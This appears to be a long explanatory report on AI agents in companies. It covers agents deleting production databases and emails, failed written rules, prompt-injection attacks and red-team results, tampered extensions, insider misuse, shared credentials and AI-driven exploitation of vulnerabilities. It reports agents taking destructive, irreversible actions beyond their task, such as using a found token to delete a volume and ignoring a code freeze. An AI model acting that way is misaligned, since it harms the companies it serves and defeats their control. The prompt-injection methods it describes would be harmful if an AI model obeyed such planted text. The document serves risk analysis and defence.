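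Wang and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this. They built 108 replications of 96 incidents, each with a hazard such as the shared database, and nearly all had at least one control version without the hazard. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on both versions. Depending on the model, the agents did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. In a smaller set of replications where the models failed most often, the researchers sometimes provided a safe way to do the task, such as a command that runs the tests on a temporary database. Agents still did harm in 67% to 100% of sessions when the task description didn't mention the safe method, and in 17% to 60% when it did.

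An agent can take a harmful action only if it has the permissions to do so. The PocketOS agent found them in a file. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, so the agent there inherited the engineer's permissions. This is convenient because nobody has to work out which permissions the agent needs. But an engineer's permissions usually cover everything she might have to do in an emergency, which is far more than an agent needs to fix one small problem.

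The most common cause was acting on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database, file path, recipient or amount. Wang and colleagues attributed 23 of the 72 harmful cases to this. In another 21, the agent took a serious step that a human process would have limited or held for confirmation. The exact numbers are uncertain because AI models assigned the causes, and when another model labelled the 72 cases again, it chose the same cause in 55 of them.

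Test and live systems are easy to confuse because they are meant to look alike. A volume's identifier may be a string of letters and digits that doesn't show which environment uses it. Even when the information is available, an agent may not use it. Wang and colleagues had a model examine 164 harmful sessions by two agents. In 64 of them, the agent had read something that showed the hazard before causing harm. The agent's text didn't identify the hazard beforehand in any of the 164.

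Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents written rules. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that the barriers must be in the API and the token system. A written rule is part of the model's input, along with the task, the files and anything else it reads, and it influences the output but does not determine it. If the agent's token lacks permission to delete, the API refuses every deletion, whatever the model produces.

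Rules can also fail because their wording doesn't cover a case or because the agent no longer has them in its context. The rule that PocketOS's agent quoted in its explanation forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. It doesn't mention deleting a database, though a human engineer would presumably see that this is worse and that the rule's purpose covers it. In another case that Wang and colleagues collected, a user had told an assistant called OpenClaw only to suggest which emails to delete. When the conversation grew long, the software shortened it to save space, and the instruction was lost. The assistant then deleted more than 200 emails.

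Written rules do sometimes work. When Wang and colleagues ran two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, through the Replit replication, both asked for permission because of the code freeze and neither deleted anything. GPT-5.6-luna also deleted nothing when the researchers ran it 60 more times on that replication. Yet across all five models, agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions. The same rule can therefore work almost perfectly with one model and fail with another, and a company that switches models may not notice the difference until something goes wrong. Repeating a rule doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the smaller set of difficult replications, agents did harm in 85% to 98% of sessions, and in 67% to 80% when the researchers restated the rule in the user's message.

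A mistake usually becomes a disaster when a command takes effect at once and cannot be undone. For example, Apple's iCloud can keep a document online and leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. An agent that reorganises a folder may copy the placeholders, confirm that the copies match them, and then delete the originals, which destroys the documents. Codex CLI and Claude Code both made this mistake in all three of their sessions. If they had moved the originals to a recycle bin instead, the documents could have been recovered.

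### User error or AI error?

Amazon's defence of Kiro is a serious objection to the argument above. If an engineer with excessive permissions can delete the same environment by hand, perhaps these are ordinary access errors and the agent is incidental. The Daily WTF, a website that collects software disasters, takes a similar view of PocketOS, calling the poorly supervised agent only one factor. Others would include a powerful token in an ordinary file, an API that deleted storage without confirmation, and the lack of a recent backup that Crane could reach.

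People also cause such accidents without AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google's cloud division deleted a $124 billion fund's infrastructure. The deletion also affected the copies Google kept in more than one region, and only a backup with another company saved the data. TV4's investigation likewise blamed a person and a failed backup.

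The replications also support the objection to some extent. The harm almost disappeared when the researchers removed the hazard but kept the same model and task. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in how often agents did harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. A company would therefore gain more from separating its test database from its live one than from switching to another of these models. Better models also help. On 63 of the replications, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

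But none of this shows that an agent is at least as safe as a person with the same permissions. Wang and colleagues compared agents with each other, not with human engineers doing the same tasks. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Amazon also sells such tools, so it has a reason to prefer "user error" as an explanation.

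Agents may go wrong differently from human engineers. An engineer who runs into a credential problem in staging is unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and then use it to delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab argues that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and may make things worse. He gives no data, and Railway benefits if readers focus on the agent rather than on Railway's API. But his observations fit the PocketOS case, in which the agent went well beyond its task.

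Agents can also repeat the same mistake consistently. GPT-5.6-luna ran a cleanup script that wrongly reached the user's home directory in all 30 repeated sessions. If a thousand companies use the same model, they may all be exposed to the same error, while a thousand engineers would probably make more varied mistakes. And since an agent can work around the clock, a company may run many more commands than it did when people typed them, which would lead to more accidents even if each command were as safe as a person's.

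According to the Financial Times's account, the Kiro outage happened because the agent chose deletion and its permissions allowed it. Both were necessary, so the outage can be described as both "user error" and "AI error". Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented it, but the agent's choice also mattered, because a conventional developer tool does not choose by itself to delete an environment.

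The practical disagreement is about what companies should assume when they grant access. An employer can tolerate an engineer having broad permissions partly because it trusts her to know when not to use them. If it gives an agent the same permissions, it relies on a kind of judgement that it may never have tested. This would be a reason to give agents less access than people even if both made equally many mistakes, because a company can question an engineer about her reasons and train her, while an agent's explanation may be invented.

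### Why press reports cannot give a failure rate

Nobody has published how many tasks agents attempt on live systems, so their failure rate is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that newspapers report 60 serious accidents in a year. That would be one accident in 100,000 tasks if agents carried out 6 million tasks that year, but one in 100 million if they carried out 6 billion.

The number of failures is also unknown. Companies have little reason to publicise accidents that customers did not notice, and the Kiro outage became public only because employees spoke to a journalist. Harmless events are rarely counted, although an airline would want to know about similar near misses. The two agents in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* that deleted production tables may have triggered alerts, but the organisation did not record a security incident because the deletions were authorised and did no damage.

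Other errors push the count up. A story about a runaway AI agent attracts more attention than one about a careless employee, and corrections spread slowly. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) opens with the claim that an AI agent deleted the Swedish season, directly below a subtitle that gives TV4's explanation of human error. Incident databases can repeat such errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss" at PocketOS, although Railway recovered the data.

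Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Two, including the Swedish case, contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. So most records describe something that happened, but almost a third contain a mistake.

The growth in reports is just as hard to interpret. In the same catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but companies also used more of them, and journalists had learned to look for such stories.

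Laboratory results do not establish how often agents cause accidents in production. Wang and colleagues measured harm rates of 18% to 33%, but only in situations they selected because an agent had already failed there, and most working days include no such situation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a benchmark in which researchers ran 328 tasks with built-in risks on each of 20 combinations of model and harness, 6,560 trials in total. The book also warns against treating the lack of production figures as reassurance. A company whose agent can reach a production token can work out what it would lose if the agent used it, even without an industry-wide failure rate.

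## How can people misuse or manipulate a company's agent?

Most of the harmful incidents Wang and colleagues collected involved no attacker, so deliberate attacks account for a small part of the damage known so far. They still need separate precautions, because a company can reduce accidents by testing an agent on its ordinary work, but an attacker looks for cases nobody tested. Even if the company's own software has no flaws, an outsider can hide instructions in text the agent reads or tamper with a tool it depends on, and an employee can ask the agent for something his role forbids.

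### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack. The attacker types database commands into a field on a website, and the database carries them out. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

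A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, no matter who wrote which part. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide an instruction in his CV to approve him, and the model may follow it.

An attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent, not an account at the company. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention phishing emails that get an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and web searches that return hidden instructions along with the results. A coding agent can pick up hidden instructions from comments or settings files in someone else's code. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

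Developers can make the attacks harder by marking outside text as data, training models to prioritise the user's instructions, and screening incoming material. David C thinks such measures are worth having, but he distrusts filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### Why more access means more damage

An attacker who redirects an agent can make it do only what its tools and access tokens allow. David C therefore tells designers to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

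Suppose the billing company also has an agent that answers support tickets. If the agent only reads a ticket and drafts a reply, instructions hidden in the ticket can spoil the draft, but the employee who reads it may notice. If the agent can also look up customer records, the draft might contain another customer's address, but the address stays inside the company until someone sends the reply. If the agent also sends replies itself, the attacker who wrote the ticket receives the address and can get more by writing more tickets.

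Developers call this combination of access to private data, exposure to outside material and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Each ability is useful and fairly safe without the other two, so different teams can add them at different times until the company has all three. Permission to change things is dangerous even when no data leaves the company. For example, a support agent that can issue refunds could be tricked into paying an attacker.

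An agent can leak information through almost any contact with another computer, so blocking email isn't enough to prevent leaks. AWS (2025) disclosed that its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, could leak information in this way if a developer accepted a suggestion that came from injected instructions. The assistant could run the commands involved without asking for confirmation, until AWS changed it to ask first.

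David C also repeats a rule from a discussion between two programmers, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that has read a customer's ticket could do only what the customer could do. The rule would prevent most of the harm described here, but it would also prevent a lot of useful work. The agent that investigated the failed billing job had to read logs containing text typed by customers, so under this rule it could not have repaired the invoices afterwards.

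### How often do the attacks succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 simulated scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

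Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly harder to hijack, so a company can't assume that a more capable model is secure.

A 0.5% success rate understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so participants weren't running out of effective attacks.

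The conditions favoured the attackers, however. They could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which an outsider usually would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound for attacks that use a single planted text and cannot adapt it to the agent's response, not as the frequency of real attacks. The models date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off. AI companies whose models were tested helped sponsor the competition and write the paper, but so did British and American government institutes.

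One of those institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones. The reverse was not true. Some attacks also worked across many tasks. Attackers may therefore be able to prepare an attack on a model they can test freely and use it against companies whose systems they have never seen.

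### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Newer models have done much better in at least one test. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. Trajectory Labs tested the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026, running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, for a total of 720 attempts per model and mode. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

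Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results. "Auto mode" and "Auto-review" are the two products' software checks, which allow or block each action in place of a person.

| Model | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
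| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Forty-two of the 720 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on, and none succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode.

Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it in an announcement promoting the feature. The company did not see the scenarios beforehand, so it could not prepare its models for them. But a company that commissions a test can usually choose not to publish a bad result.

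The fixed set of attacks is a bigger limitation. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the reported results, and then used them unchanged on the others. This might have made the test harder for Anthropic, if attacks tuned on one Claude model work best on related models, or easier, if Anthropic had already trained the older model's weaknesses out of its successors. Either way, nobody adjusted the attacks when they failed, whereas a real attacker would. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences against which attacks had a reported success rate of zero. CAISI likewise argues that security tests have to keep changing.

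The ten repetitions also add less evidence than they seem to. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, finding none that worked would still be compatible with about 4% of such attacks working. But they are not, because attackers would look for the ones that work.

The comparison with OpenAI left out any safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, because Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both agents to a browser. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, so the 5.83% may overstate the risk for a customer who uses OpenAI's extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results on 7 August, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

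If the 0.09% success rate covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts with no permission checks. The models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resist known kinds of attack, but very weak evidence that auto mode works. More attacks got past GPT-5.6 Sol without OpenAI's check, and turning the check on cut their success rate by more than two-thirds.

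A more recent independent result shows that zero successful attacks in a fixed test guarantees little. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported on 27 August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code in auto mode. The attack gets the agent to run harmful code from outside, and by Rehberger's count it works 80% of the time. In a few cases, the agent tried to stop the code and auto mode blocked it from doing so. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often 72 existing attacks worked, while Rehberger set out to find one that would work.

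*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in customers worrying about such attacks, and Anthropic has one in customers feeling safe from them.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

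David C thinks it very possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection in the way they can prevent SQL injection, because models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. He advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote in May 2026 that strong controls on what goes into an agent can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

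Anthropic is more optimistic. Its product manager Cat Wu said of auto mode that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", according to Willison (2026). His article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, appeared before Rehberger's result. Willison, a programmer who has followed prompt injection for years, wanted more independent confirmation and preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

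David C claimed, before the Trajectory Labs evaluation, that the risk will not reach zero. The evaluation doesn't refute this, because a model that resists all but a tiny share of attacks still carries some risk. With the newer models, though, it is less clear how much the remaining risk matters. For an agent that summarises public web pages, one successful attack in a thousand may be acceptable. The same rate is more serious for an agent that can delete the customer database, because one success is enough to delete it and the attacker chooses how often to try.

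### Tampered extensions, packages and connectors

Agents rely on software that other people write, including extensions that add an agent or another tool to a programmer's editor, packages of ready-made code, and connectors that link an agent to a service such as a calendar. If someone tampers with this software at its source, customers install the attacker's code themselves, often through an automatic update.

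In July 2025, an intruder tampered with Amazon's Q Developer extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that builds the extension held an access token with permissions that were too broad. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code. The malicious code was automatically included in version 1.84.0, which AWS distributed to customers, but a syntax error prevented it from running. AWS then revoked the token, removed the code and released a clean version.

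Customers were lucky that the intruder wrote the code incorrectly, because nothing in AWS's advisory suggests that a safeguard would have stopped it otherwise. Customers could not have prevented the attack by managing their own tokens well, since the token with overly broad permissions belonged to the supplier.

On 17 February 2026, a similar attack hit Cline, another coding agent, and this time the added code worked. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that someone used a stolen token to publish a modified version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted a user's emails in one of Wang and colleagues' cases. The advisory rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the intruder changed nothing else. But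 developers who installed the update had an agent on their computers that neither they nor their employers had chosen, and the intruder could have added something much worse.

The weakness behind the theft was that an agent at Cline was open to prompt injection. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that the company had set up the agent to sort the problem reports that users submit on GitHub, the site where it keeps its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands. The agent had no permission to change the code, but an attacker who hijacked it could have reached the tokens that Cline uses to publish releases. Cline compares the arrangement to letting every GitHub user run commands on its system.

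A security researcher, Adnan Khan, had reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace the exposed tokens, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed token active, which someone used eight days later.

Tampering can do far more damage than it did in these two cases. *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes one such theft. Attackers altered Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor, and copied GitHub's internal code repositories after the altered version reached an employee's computer. Because the editor updates its extensions automatically, users could receive the altered version without doing anything.

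CISA recommends locking a system to exact package versions and waiting at least three hours before installing a new package, to give others time to spot a problem. A three-hour wait would not have been enough in Cline's case, because the unauthorised release stayed up for eight hours. Waiting longer would catch more tampering but also delay urgent security fixes.

A connector's replies go into the model's input, so a tampered connector can inject instructions every time the agent uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn of malicious tools with names that resemble trusted ones. An agent chooses tools partly by their descriptions and is more likely to choose one that is described persuasively. The agencies recommend that companies restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions.

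Attackers can also get in through a project from an outside source. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon's coding plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's settings files could run automatically. Someone who has just downloaded a project to work on it will probably agree.

### Employees who use an agent to exceed their own role

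An employee can misuse an agent by giving it instructions openly, without tricking it with hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine a company whose agent installs security updates and can write to almost any file. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install an update on every computer and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. The employee could not have deleted the logs himself, and investigators lose records that might have shown what else he did.

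A program with extensive permissions sometimes acts for someone who has fewer, and nobody checks whether that person is allowed to do what they ask. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. It is older than AI, but a conventional program usually offers a fixed set of functions that its developers can check one by one, whereas an agent accepts any request that an employee can put into words.

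The agencies give two everyday examples of excessive access: a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Misusing either one does not require a skilled attacker. A curious employee could ask the calendar assistant when his manager is meeting the head of personnel and what the meeting is about.

Defences against prompt injection offer little protection against a dishonest employee. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, checks whether an agent's actions match what the user wants. That helps against a stranger who has hidden instructions in a web page, but the dishonest employee is the user, and the agent is doing what he wants. The company has to check his authority instead, which it can do by having the agent act with the permissions of whoever makes the request. The agent would then refuse to change an invoice for someone who isn't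 allowed to change invoices. This is harder when an agent works overnight for a whole department, because no single person is making the request.

Staff can also gain access they should not have by accident. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* covers an incident at Meta that The Information first reported. An employee had asked an AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. When someone followed its advice, engineers without authorisation could see large amounts of company and user data. A dishonest engineer could have misused that access while it lasted.

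The agencies' insider cases are hypothetical, and the number of real ones is unknown. A company would find such a case mainly through its logs, which are of little use if they can't show who asked the agent to act.

### Shared credentials

A log normally records which account or token was used for an action. If an agent uses an engineer's token, the log shows the engineer's name whether she typed the command, asked the agent to run it, or didn't know that the agent was following instructions from a web page.

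Giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common, and NIST's *Back to the Future* describes it as the same mistake as sharing passwords, which security staff have warned against for decades. Many of these credentials are long-lived tokens that work for anyone who has them. People often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs, where an agent may find them, as the PocketOS agent did. NIST wants every agent to have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it.

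A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, suggests that many companies are far from this. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) summarises answers from 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026:

- 68% could not clearly distinguish the actions of agents from those of people.
- 43% used shared service accounts, which belong to a system and not to a person, for their agents.
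- 31% let agents operate under employees' identities.
- 74% said that agents often receive more access than they need.

Aembit, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions, sells identity management for agents, so it had an interest in finding a problem. The sample is also small. The figures on accounts are probably more reliable than the one on excessive access, because respondents can look up which accounts their agents use but have to judge how much access is too much.

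Suppose five agents share one service account, and someone uses it to delete a table of payments. The log shows the account but not which agent ran the command or who asked for it. An employee who gave the order can blame a malfunction, and innocent colleagues may have trouble proving they weren't involved. An attacker who has stolen the account's token also looks like one of the agents, and may not trigger an alarm because the monitoring software treats that account's activity as normal.

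Sharing also makes it harder to stop an attack. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, the most common way to contain an agent was to disable its identity or revoke its token (49%). If the five agents share a token, revoking it stops all of them, perhaps including the one that processes customers' payments. The company must then either interrupt its service or leave the attacker connected while it works out which agent he is using.

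## Why do newly found vulnerabilities make firms more cautious?

A company can give each agent its own tightly limited token and still lose that token through a flaw in the software that stores it. The software used to build and run agents has vulnerabilities, like any other software. A capable agent may also find a flaw in a system it can reach and exploit that flaw to do things its token doesn't permit. Attackers have begun to use AI to find vulnerabilities and write exploits, so companies have less time to install fixes.

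Some people argue instead that if attackers move within hours, a company shouldn't make a patch wait for a person's approval. It is unclear how many firms restrict their agents because of new vulnerabilities. Leaders in Caylent's survey named security most often as the department that holds agents back, but they may have been thinking of other dangers.

### From discovery to repair

A vulnerability can sit in a program for years before anyone notices it. In the best case, a researcher discovers it and reports it privately to the software's maintainers. They write and release a patch, usually with an advisory that describes the flaw. At about the same time, the flaw gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number.

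When a vulnerability is published, customers learn that they need the patch, but attackers also learn where to look. An attacker can study what the patch changed and write an exploit that works against everyone who hasn't installed it. A company is safe from that exploit once it installs the patch, unless someone has already broken in.

Sometimes an attacker discovers the flaw first and exploits it before it is patched. Google counts a vulnerability as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public.

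AI shortens some of these stages more than others. It has made discovery faster and can cut the time needed to write an exploit to hours. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, reported the first zero-day exploit it believes was developed with AI. A criminal had planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented this. When two flaws in PaperCut's print management software became public that summer, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

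Installing the fix takes much longer. A company has to find out which of its machines run the affected program, test the patch and choose a time when an interruption will do little harm. Flaws took 38 days on average to fix in 2025, down from 63 the year before, according to Synack, a company that tests its customers' security by attacking their systems (summarised in Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours*, 2026).

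AI also helps defenders, who can search their own code before anyone else does. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects software to become harder to exploit than ever once developers use AI to check it as they write. He runs Google's security products business, so he has a reason to be hopeful. But he warns of a dangerous period before then, while companies still depend on older code that nobody has checked this way.

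### More flaws, few of them exploited

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had doubled that year, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw attacks on only one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. That share will probably rise a little, because when Google published its statistics, attackers had had only weeks to use the flaws disclosed in August.

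Even so, attackers are exploiting more vulnerabilities. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18. Within that total, zero-days rose from eight to 11 a month, and flaws that attackers first used after a patch was out rose from about two and a half to seven.

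Google thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to search for unknown flaws. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a count of exploited flaws doesn't include the tools attackers used. Zero-days also jumped to 22 in August. If that continues, patched flaws will no longer account for most of the growth.

Half of the vulnerabilities that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run their own code on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities. Google attributes the difference largely to researchers pointing their agents at critical software, where a flaw is more likely to be serious whoever finds it, so the difference doesn't show that AI is better than people at finding serious flaws. The count of AI discoveries is also too low, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies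 often fix such flaws without publishing anything.

A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software shows how a well-meant discovery can help attackers. Hacktron's AI research agent found the flaw, which outsiders could use without logging in. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven days. They stole data and installed malicious software.

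So far, attackers are known to have used few of the vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 1,061 such vulnerabilities, of which attackers are known to have used 14. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general by VulnCheck's count, which is broader than Google's. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI. Of these, 126 have become CVE entries, and attackers have used one.

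In August, Cyber Daily's *AI-driven disclosures are collapsing the window for defenders to patch vulnerabilities* (2026) quoted Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7, who called AI a "hyper-efficient scanner", not yet an autonomous weapon. Disclosures of severe flaws had doubled within a year, from 4,268 to 8,539 a quarter, but the number that attackers were confirmed to be using had slipped to 40. Beek thought attackers mostly used the obvious ways in, such as management pages left open to the internet without a login. He is probably still right about that, but two reports in November described autonomous attacks, which he had not yet seen.

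### Attacks by AI agents in the autumn of 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes a program called exploit_agent, which the group's researchers found on a server that an attacker had left exposed. The program was connected to several language models. Each time the makers of popular web software announced a patch, it compared the code before and after, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, with no person involved. Two months earlier, Google had reported that it knew of no fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

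The server also held data taken from victims, so whoever ran it had broken into real systems. It is less clear how many of those break-ins the program carried out, because Riley mentions other attack tools on the same server that the attacker may have used.

Amazon's case, published four days later, is better documented because the company could read the attacker's records. On 10 September it had found an open server running Cairn, a free framework that coordinates several AI agents. The attacker had given the agents the addresses of servers at East Asian universities and told them to gain access, and the agents chose every step after that. Amazon believes with moderate confidence that the attacker has links to China.

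Greig (2026) explains in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that most of what the agents tried did not work. They spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one target without success. On another, they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, and none worked. The third target ran MONAI Label, a free tool that uses AI to help label medical images. There the agents discovered a flaw that no public database listed and took full control of the server. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that they used the flaw about 11 minutes after first surveying the program. The attacker then broke into a second university in the same way.

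Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. That is good evidence that the flaw wasn't public, though someone else may have known about it privately. A person chose the targets and the goal, and MONAI Label is specialist research software, which probably gets less scrutiny than a bank's website. But the agents needed no expert guidance, and Amazon points out that many security teams could not have assessed an alert by hand before such an attack was over.

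On 23 November, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal agencies until 26 November to deal with it, though they may have had no patch to install. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that no patched release existed, while Greig writes that the maintainers had fixed the bug. Both could be true if the fix was in the source code but not yet in a version users could download.

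Google and Amazon both learned of these attacks because the attackers had left their servers open to the internet. More careful attackers could be running similar agents unnoticed. But Google finds that agents left to act freely produce a lot of conspicuous activity, which for now makes them easier to detect.

### How long do attackers take?

Published estimates of the time to exploitation range from minus seven days to 80 days, mostly because they measure different things. Kutscher (2026) gives the lowest in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Rapid7 (2026) gives five days, and VulnCheck gives 80. People also attribute a figure of about ten hours to Synack.

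| Source | Measured from | Measured to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | Release of a patch | First exploitation | Mean of −7 days (2025, estimated) |
| Rapid7 | Publication of a severe flaw | CISA adds it to its list of exploited flaws | Median of 5 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE entry | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |

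Mandiant's figure is negative because attackers used many flaws before a patch existed. Since it is a mean, a few long-running zero-days can lower it a lot. Suppose attackers use one flaw 40 days before its patch, another nine days after, and a third ten days after. The mean is minus seven days, yet patching within a week could have prevented two of the three attacks. Kutscher takes the figure to mean that exploitation before a patch is routine, which may be true, but the mean alone can't establish it.

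Rapid7's five-day median covers only severe flaws. CISA lists a flaw after it has evidence of attacks, so the first attack normally comes before the listing. Half of the flaws reached the list within five days, but some of the others took months, which raised the mean to 28.5 days, according to CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026), which cites the same Rapid7 report.

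VulnCheck includes every flaw that became known as exploited during the half-year, however old it was. If criminals start using a flaw from 2021, it enters the data as a five-year delay, which is why the median is so much longer. Attackers had already used 23% of the flaws by the day their CVE entries appeared, down from 29% in 2025. A VulnCheck researcher told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*) that some of these were not zero-days, because the software's maker had published an advisory before the CVE entry appeared.

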